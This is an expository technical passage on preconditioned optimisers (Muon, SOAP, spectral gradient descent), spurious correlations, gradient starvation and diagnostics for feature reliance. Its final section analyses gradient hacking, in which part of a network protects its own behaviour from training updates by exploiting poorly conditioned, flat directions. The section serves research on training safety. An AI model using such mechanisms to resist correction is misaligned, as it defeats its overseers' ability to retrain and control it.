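*Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (Braun, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar analysis of Muon, but without momentum and with UVᵀ computed exactly. This simplified method is called spectral gradient descent. The paper studies phase retrieval, where the target is the square of the input's component along an unknown signal direction, plus noise. The network sums the squares of its hidden units. The input variance is 1 + λ along one direction, the spike, and 1 in all directions perpendicular to it, including the signal direction. This resembles having two similar features and a target that depends only on their difference. The network has only one output, but its hidden units start with weights pointing in different directions, so the gradient does not have rank one.

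If the hidden units start small and at right angles to one another, three numbers describe the whole network: the squared size of its weights along the signal, along the spike and along each remaining direction. Under gradient flow, they initially grow exponentially, at rates of 24, 8(1 + λ) and 8. The weights along the spike therefore grow faster than those along the signal when λ exceeds 2. At λ = 198, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.99, the spike's rate is about 66 times the signal's. Under spectral gradient descent, the square roots of all three numbers grow by η per step, so a large variance along the spike does not make its weights grow faster.

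In both methods, the spike eventually stops growing and the signal takes over. Braun and colleagues prove that in d dimensions, spectral gradient descent reaches this point within order √(d + λ) steps, where λ is the size of the spike. Their upper bound for gradient descent at its largest permitted step size is of order λ ln d. For a spike of size d, the bounds are of order √d for spectral gradient descent and d ln d for gradient descent. For a spike of size ln d, the smallest the theory allows, gradient descent has the smaller bound in high dimensions. Both results assume exact gradients, and because they are only upper bounds, they do not prove that gradient descent must be slower.

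The simulations used random starting weights and finite batches. With 300 inputs, 100 hidden units and a strong spike, gradient descent failed to find the signal within 1,000 steps at moderately large step sizes, while spectral gradient descent found it over a wide range of step sizes. In another test, the variances fell off as a power law and the signal lay among the directions with the smallest variances. Gradient descent stayed almost at right angles to the signal throughout, whereas spectral gradient descent gradually turned towards it. The loss was erratic for both methods and showed little of this difference.

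### The dispute over generalisation

Wadia and colleagues argued that second-order methods, like whitening, can make a network worse at predicting new examples. Amari and colleagues gave a more mixed answer in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020), which analyses linear models with more inputs than examples. Many weight vectors w then fit the training data perfectly, and the preconditioner P determines which one training finds. Starting from zero, it is the one with the smallest

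wᵀP⁻¹w.

Amari and colleagues split the test error into variance, which comes from noise in the labels, and bias, which remains without noise. The natural gradient has P = Σ⁻¹ and so finds the fit with the smallest wᵀΣw, the average squared output on new data. Fitting the noise therefore changes new predictions as little as possible, which gives the lowest possible variance. Bias is lowest when P favours the directions in which the correct weights are large, so plain gradient descent gives the lowest bias if those weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Damping gives a compromise between the two methods.

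Here Σ has to be the true covariance of the inputs, which one could estimate from extra unlabelled data. A preconditioner computed only from the training examples leads to the same fit as gradient descent.

The low variance also holds only if the test data have the same correlations as the training data. Suppose the two-feature model has a single training example, (1, 0.9), with a target of 1 that is pure noise. Gradient descent fits it with weights of about (0.55, 0.50), and the natural gradient with (3.89, −3.21). On new data with ρ = 0.99, the average squared output is 1.10 for gradient descent and 0.71 for the natural gradient, so the natural gradient's fit to the noise does less harm. On decorrelated data, the average squared output is 0.55 for gradient descent and 25.5 for the natural gradient.

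Yoshida and Nitanda (2025), in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, extended the question to nonlinear networks with preconditioners of the form P = Σ^p. In a linear model, this preconditioner makes the learning speed along a direction proportional to λ^(1+p). Setting p = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent, and p = −1 makes all speeds equal. At p = −2, the model in the running example would learn along the difference direction 199 times as fast as along the common direction.

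They proved that p can determine what a unit learns without affecting its final loss. The theorem covers a single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs and a target that depends equally on every input direction, once each direction is scaled to variance 1. A higher p makes the unit more sensitive to high-variance directions. In the limit as the starting weights approach zero, the unit ends up responding only to the highest-variance direction if p is above −1, and only to the lowest-variance direction if p is below −1. If p is exactly −1, the unit keeps the proportions it started with.

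Whether this helps depends on which inputs determine the target. Yoshida and Nitanda trained networks with 256 hidden units on 200 noisy examples with ten inputs. A larger p gave a lower test error when the target depended on the one high-variance input, and a smaller p did when it depended on the one low-variance input. Both effects grew with the noise. A low p thus speeds up learning of a real signal in a low-variance direction, but makes the network fit noise if there is no signal there.

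The choice of preconditioner matters even more if a correlation breaks. Another experiment used images of handwritten digits with faint noise added, in a different pattern for each digit, so that either the digit or the noise was enough to predict the label. All the optimizers compared had near-perfect validation accuracy. Gradient descent did better than second-order methods such as K-FAC when the noise no longer matched the label at test time, but worse when the digit no longer matched. A preconditioner can therefore lead a network to rely on either the right feature or the wrong one.

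If the later task is unknown, it may be safest to treat all directions equally. Yoshida and Nitanda trained networks on one task, then kept the first layer fixed and retrained the second layer on a task whose signal lay at the opposite end of the variance range. The best p for the second task was −1, whether the first task's signal had high or low variance.

### Speed gains in large language models

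Muon and SOAP speed up the training of language models, but estimates of the gain vary. Jordan and colleagues estimate that Muon improves sample efficiency by over 30%, so it needs at least 23% less data to make the same progress. Qiu and colleagues describe later studies that disagree. One found Muon consistently twice as fast as AdamW, while another found a speedup of at most 1.4 times, which shrank to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights.

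Qiu and colleagues suspected that poorly chosen settings explained much of the disagreement. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change with model size, then trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were consistently about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The gain quickly disappeared as the models grew when the scaling was incorrect.

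The gains persist in much larger models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on models with up to 72 billion weights, of which 8 billion are active for any one token (a word or word fragment). Muon and SOAP consistently did better than AdamW, and they kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. SOAP's loss sometimes jumped at large batch sizes because its eigenvectors lagged behind the gradients. Updating them at every step, together with a better estimate of L and R, removed the jumps and left SOAP slightly ahead of Muon.

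These results measure the average loss on ordinary text, so they do not show that the models separate similar features better. In the two-feature regression, going from (½, ½) to (1, 0) lowers the training loss by only 0.5% of its starting value. An optimizer that reached (½, ½) in half the time would look twice as fast without having separated the two features. In language models, small differences in loss also correspond to large differences in speed. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in computation. Better tolerance of large batches, more stable training or faster learning of rare words could each account for a change of that size.

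## Checking that the network uses the right feature

A low training loss doesn't show that a model has told x1 and x2 apart, because almost any division of the weight between them gives a low loss. With weights (1 − a, a), the training loss is a²(1−ρ) and the decorrelated loss is a². At ρ = 0.99, the training loss is at most 0.01 for every a between 0 and 1, so (½, ½) is one of many models with a near-zero training loss. Testing on held-out data from the same source doesn't help, because x1 and x2 have the same correlation there.

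In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture in a set of training photographs, then trained an image network on them. The network correctly classified 100% of the training images and 100% of test images altered in the same way. It classified 43.2% of the unaltered test images correctly, which is worse than guessing.

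### Test data where the features disagree

The most direct check is to test the network on data where the two features are uncorrelated, measuring accuracy separately on examples where they agree and where they disagree. Suppose x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1 and the label is x1. When the features disagree, a classifier that uses x1 scores 100%, one that uses x2 scores 0%, and one that weights them equally does no better than chance. The network passes if it is equally accurate on both groups and fails if there is a large gap. With 100 disagreements, the measured accuracy has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. At a correlation of ρ = 0.99, finding that many takes about 20,000 ordinary examples, so one usually has to construct them.

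A network can pass this test and still use the wrong feature. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained networks on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are wrong at random, so perfect recognition of the digits would score 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test images, while training with a penalty on large outputs reached 68.4%. But when the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to follow the colour. In the second network, the digit simply outweighed it. (The researchers tuned the settings on the test data, so 68.4% is probably optimistic.)

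A balanced test set also covers only the features that someone thought to balance. If the network relies on a third feature that still correlates with the label, the test won't reveal it.

### Pairs of examples that differ in one feature

Changing one feature of an example while keeping the other fixed shows how much the model's output on that example depends on the changed feature. In the regression, raising x1 by 1 changes the output by w1, and raising x2 by 1 changes it by w2. A model passes if its output changes with x1 but not with x2. With weights (½, ½), either change raises the output by ½, so the model fails. For Waterbirds, the two examples would show the same bird on different backgrounds.

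Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, use a related measure. They replace the correct feature with an unrelated one, keep the wrong feature, and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. In the two-feature regression this covariance is ρ·w2, which is 0 when the weights (w1, w2) are (1, 0), 0.495 at (½, ½) and 0.99 at (0, 1).

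The ridge penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss provably lies in a range where this covariance is positive and still rising. In the running example with 200 noisy examples, the covariance averages zero without a penalty but is about 0.25 with the best penalty. Tuning on ordinary validation data can therefore select a model that partly relies on the wrong feature.

The result of a pair test can depend on the starting example. For example, the earlier student that computes ReLU(x1 + x2) instead of ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) responds correctly to small changes unless x1 and x2 start with opposite signs. Large changes can move the input far from the training data, where a network may behave erratically. At ρ = 0.99, raising x1 alone by 1 moves the difference between the features by seven standard deviations. With a classifier, comparing the raw outputs is better than comparing the predicted labels,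 because a confident prediction can shift a lot without changing the label.

### A probe of the hidden layers

A probe is a simple model, usually logistic regression, that predicts a feature from the activations of a hidden layer. If it recovers x1 accurately on new data, the layer contains the information needed to separate the features. If it does no better than chance, the later layers cannot use x1, unless the layer represents x1 in a way that a linear probe cannot read. The probe needs decorrelated data because at ρ = 0.99 a layer that contains only x2 would seem to contain x1.

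A network can learn the right feature without relying on it for its output. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares training methods on images that combine a digit with a photograph, where the digit is the misleading feature. A network trained with Adam was 14.2% accurate on the worst combination of digit and photograph. After the researchers refitted only its output layer on suitable data, the accuracy rose to 84.7%. The hidden layers had learned to tell the photographs apart, but the original output layer relied mostly on the digits.

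A probe can also succeed because of information that was there before training. For example, in the two-feature regression, a probe on the raw inputs recovers x1 perfectly. The same probe therefore needs to be run on the untrained or pretrained network too, to measure how much training improves its results.

### The error over the course of training

Tracking the decorrelated loss during training shows whether the model is still separating the features or has stopped, which a single measurement at the end cannot show. Under gradient flow, once the regression has learned the common direction, this loss is 0.25·exp(−2(1−ρ)t). It halves every 35 time units at ρ = 0.99 and every 347 at ρ = 0.999, so it follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A model whose loss is still falling steadily on that scale passes the check, even if the loss is high, and more training is justified. The model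 fails if the curve levels off well above the training loss.

A flat curve can mislead, though, because it may be a plateau that ends when the hidden units split. Anyone who uses the curve to decide when to stop training also needs a second decorrelated set for the final measurement, because the first no longer gives an unbiased result.

### Boolean features with a misleading companion

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) combined several of these tests in an experiment where they controlled the correlation and the difficulty of each feature. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One group of positions determines the core feature, which always equals the label. A separate group determines the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining positions are irrelevant. The correlation between the two features is 2λ − 1, so λ = 0.9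 means a correlation of 0.8.

Each feature is either a parity, which is the product of all its positions, or a staircase, which is the sign of a sum such as x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. Both kinds become harder to learn as the number of positions grows, but the difficulty increases much faster for parities. The researchers trained a network with 100 hidden units on a continuous stream of new examples and counted the passes until the correlation between its predictions and the core feature reached 0.95 on balanced data.

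Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, though even one nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. λ had little effect up to about 0.8, above which the delay rose sharply. At λ = 0.99, the network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With a fixed number of examples it often did not, so a delay in training can become a permanent error when data are limited.

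The hidden units divided into two groups, one with large weights on the spurious positions and one on the core positions. Almost all of the spurious units kept their role after the core units learned the correct feature. The researchers looked for the same division in image networks by refitting the output layer for each feature and counting the units that received large weights.

| Dataset | Units for the core feature | Units for the spurious feature | Units for both |
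|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
| Dominoes (stacked images) | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| CelebA (faces) | 149 | 134 | 12 |

These overlaps are weaker evidence than they look, because the last hidden layer of the ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, and random selections of the same sizes would share about 5, 3 and 10 units. The Boolean networks give better evidence because their weights show which positions each unit uses.

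Refitting the output layer on balanced data works mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious units. In the parity task, the average output weight of the core units was 1.6 times that of the spurious units before refitting and 57 times afterwards. But refitting cannot supply what the hidden layers never learned. In a harder image task, the core feature was cat or dog and the spurious feature was truck or car, with λ = 0.95. Refitting raised accuracy on balanced data from about 69% to 78%, compared with 85% for a network trained without the correlation.

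Qiu, Kuang and Goel also tested methods that look for the exceptions among a network's early mistakes, as some reweighting remedies do. These methods worked when the network learned the spurious feature first. In the harder staircase and image tasks, the network learned both features at once, and the exceptions the methods identified overlapped poorly with the real ones.

### Noise and strength decide which feature wins

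If the training data favour the correct feature, patience and enough examples will eventually produce it. Whether they do depends on the noise in each feature. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a model in which the core feature predicts the label with an error of variance c², and the spurious feature is a copy of the label plus noise of variance s². The best predictor on the training data weights each source inversely to its noise, so the core feature gets a share of

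s²/(c² + s²).

This share is 80% if the core noise has half the standard deviation of the spurious noise, and 20% if it has twice the standard deviation. Longer training does not change these shares, because they minimise the training loss.

The running example with noisy targets avoids this problem because x2 is independent of the noise in the targets, so (1, 0) remains the best solution. In Ye and colleagues' model, the spurious feature copies the label, including its errors. This could happen if, for example, people labelling bird photographs sometimes guessed from the background.

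They proved that if the core feature has less noise than the spurious one, training the network and then refitting its output layer on decorrelated data brings the error to at most 1 + c²/s² times the lowest possible, plus a term that shrinks with training time. Here c and s are the standard deviations of the core and spurious noise. If c is half of s, the error is at most 25% above the minimum, apart from the shrinking term. If the core feature has more noise, the hidden layer can lose so much of that feature that refitting fails.

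In experiments on Waterbirds, where the background conflicts with the label in 5% of images, training a pretrained network on clean labels raised its worst-group accuracy, measured after refitting, by 1.8 points. When 10% of the labels were wrong, training lowered that accuracy by 5.5 points, so the pretrained features were better than those learned from the noisy labels. Freezing some of the pretrained features before training prevented most of this drop.

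Strength matters too, at least early on. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, studied a small convolutional network whose units cube their inputs. If the core and spurious features have strengths b and B, the network learns the spurious one first when

b³ < B³(2λ − 1).

λ is again the fraction of examples in which the features agree. At λ = 0.95, the condition holds for any core feature less than about 96.5% as strong as the spurious one. Such a small disadvantage is enough because each feature's growth is proportional to the square of its current size, so an early lead keeps widening. At the end of this first phase, the network's accuracy is 95% overall and 0% on the examples where the features disagree. The theorem does not cover what happens later.

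### Gradient starvation

Once one feature fits the labels, little error remains for the other to correct. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this gradient starvation. Qiu, Kuang and Goel calculated its size for their Boolean task. A network that uses only the spurious feature does best by giving its prediction a probability of λ. Its error is then 1 − λ on the fraction λ of examples where the features agree, and λ on the remaining fraction 1 − λ. Compared with training on uncorrelated features, the gradient for the core feature shrinks by a factor of

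4λ(1−λ).

This is 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and 0.02 at λ = 0.995. The second value is a fiftyfold slowdown. With ρ = 2λ − 1 it equals 1 − ρ², so the slowdown, 1/(1 − ρ²), is exactly the variance inflation factor. In the two-feature regression, if x2 alone has been fitted, so that the weights are (0, ρ), the gradient for w1 is also 1 − ρ² times its value at zero weights. For correlated features, part of what looks like starvation is therefore due to the small eigenvalue.

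Starvation can be much more severe with cross-entropy loss, even without a very small eigenvalue. Tachet des Combes and colleagues considered a class in which every example contains one feature and a tenth also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so both are completely reliable. They proved that when the network's confidence on examples with only the first feature is 99%, its confidence on an example with only the second is at most 61%. When the first figure is 99.99%, the second is still at most 72%.

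Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in very wide networks with cross-entropy loss and a small weight penalty when two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled. In a small two-dimensional task, neither longer training nor Adam made the network use the neglected feature.

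### Telling starvation from a small eigenvalue

The gradient along any direction in the space of weights is the average, over the examples, of

prediction error × sensitivity,

where the sensitivity is how much the output changes per unit of movement in that direction. Two similar features make the sensitivity small from the start. Starvation makes the error small while the sensitivity stays the same. Recording both at the start of training and again when progress stalls tells them apart.

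The table compares two linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy, starting from zero weights. In the first, x1 and x2 are each +1 or −1 with ρ = 0.99, and the direction is the difference direction. The second learns the class just described, and the direction is the weight of that class's rarer feature. The later measurement comes when the model is 99% confident about the easy-to-fit examples. The errors are for examples whose predictions depend on the direction.

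| | Similar features | Starved feature |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (root mean square), start and later | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.32 and 0.32 |
| Error, start and later | 0.5 and 0.44 | 0.5 and 0.007 |
| Gradient, start and later | 0.0035 and 0.0031 | 0.05 and 0.0007 |

A second check is to remove what the model has already learned and recompute the gradient. Setting the weight of the common feature to zero in the starved model raises the gradient from 0.0007 to about 0.04. In the model with similar features, setting the weight along the common direction to zero leaves the gradient at 0.0031.

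In a network, a suitable direction for a matched pair is the gradient of the output at one example minus the gradient at the other. The sensitivities change during training, so one has to keep measuring them. A sensitivity near zero can also mean that two hidden units have settled on the same average.

The choice of remedy depends on the diagnosis. A preconditioner helps with low sensitivity. For starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident that no error remains. This method produced the 68.4% on Colored MNIST. On CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 0.85% of the training images show blond men. A variant of the method with four settings to tune raised worst-group accuracy there from 40% to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

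### Experiments on larger models

A version of the pair test for large vision models removes parts of an image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) does this with transformers trained on ImageNet, discarding image patches to find those that strongly affect the prediction. The way a model was trained considerably affected how much it relied on patches outside the object. In some ImageNet classes, several different models relied on the wrong patches in many of the same images, which suggests that the dataset is a cause. Removing a patch also creates an unusual image, so some of the effect on the prediction may come from the gap itself.

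*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) studies why transformer language models learn punctuation and common patterns before they learn which earlier variable a piece of code refers to. It describes two causes. One is low curvature, as with similar features. The other is in the attention mechanism, which divides a total weight of 1 among earlier tokens. The gradient for a token's attention score is proportional to the weight the token already has. If a punctuation mark's score is 5 higher than the correct token's, the correct token gets a weight of about 0.007, so its score hardly changes. In the measurement above, the attention cause would appear as a sensitivity that starts at a normal level and falls during training.

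Blocking the gradients from punctuation in a small transformer made it learn the variable references sooner, and removing the punctuation from the data had a similar effect. Two larger models were then fine-tuned to fill in missing variable names, with an extra loss term that rewards attention to the correct earlier token. On Python code, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 33.5% to 36.2%, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 89.0% to 90.9%, compared with 89.3%. But the extra term also gives the model information about which token is correct, so the improvement does not prove that starvation caused the original errors.

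*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) uses the term more loosely. It argues that common, easy tokens dominate the gradient in fine-tuning, so training runs out before the model learns rarer ones. This effect is mainly a delay caused by rarity, since a token the model already predicts well contributes almost no gradient.

### Does poor conditioning protect unwanted structure?

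In AI safety, gradient hacking is a hypothetical failure in which part of a network influences the training updates so that its own behaviour survives. Conjecture's blog post *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues that this is nearly impossible under ideal gradient descent, which adjusts every weight that contributes to the loss, including those of the unwanted part. One exception it gives is a very flat, poorly conditioned region, where learning is so slow that the unwanted part could last for a whole training run. It concludes that better preconditioners or second-order methods would remove this threat, so better optimisers would also make training safer.

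The two-feature regression supports the first step. At ρ = 0.999 and step size 1, 63% of an error in the difference direction remains after 458 gradient descent steps, and this error adds almost nothing to the training loss. Multiplying the gradient by the exact inverse covariance matrix removes the error in one step.

The conclusion also requires the structure to raise the training loss at least slightly. At ρ = 1, or if the structure acts only on inputs that never occur in training, the gradient is exactly zero and a preconditioner has nothing to amplify. The preconditioner must also be accurate in the flattest directions, but practical methods use damping, which shrinks the steps there. With damping of 0.01, a step at ρ = 0.999 removes only 9% of the error. Conjecture limits the argument to supervised learning on data that the model cannot influence, because in reinforcement learning a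 model's outputs affect what it trains on next.

The argument also assumes that the training loss penalises the unwanted structure, which isn't always true. In the Boolean experiments, the spurious feature remained in the network after the network had learned the core feature. The loss formula of Qiu, Kuang and Goel explains why. At λ = 0.9, the spurious feature's best contribution to the output is 2.2 before the network has learned the core feature. This contribution falls towards 1.1 as confidence in the core feature grows. The paper says it goes to zero, but the formula gives half the starting value. Keeping some of the spurious feature therefore lowers the training loss at any finite level of confidence, so a better optimiser would also keep some of it.

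There is little direct evidence for the argument. Its author reports trying and failing to build small gradient hackers by hand, but adds that this may reflect a lack of creativity. Comparisons of optimisers provide mixed indirect evidence. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Adam had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on several datasets with misleading features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports an experiment on digit images with an added pixel that also predicts the label. Muon relied on the pixel less than SGD did when it was bright, but SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because SGD mainly learned the digit while Muon learned both features at once.

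None of these experiments involves a structure that is hard to change by training. Researchers could test this case directly by planting an unwanted behaviour along a direction known to have low curvature, training copies of the network with different preconditioners, and comparing how quickly the behaviour disappears.
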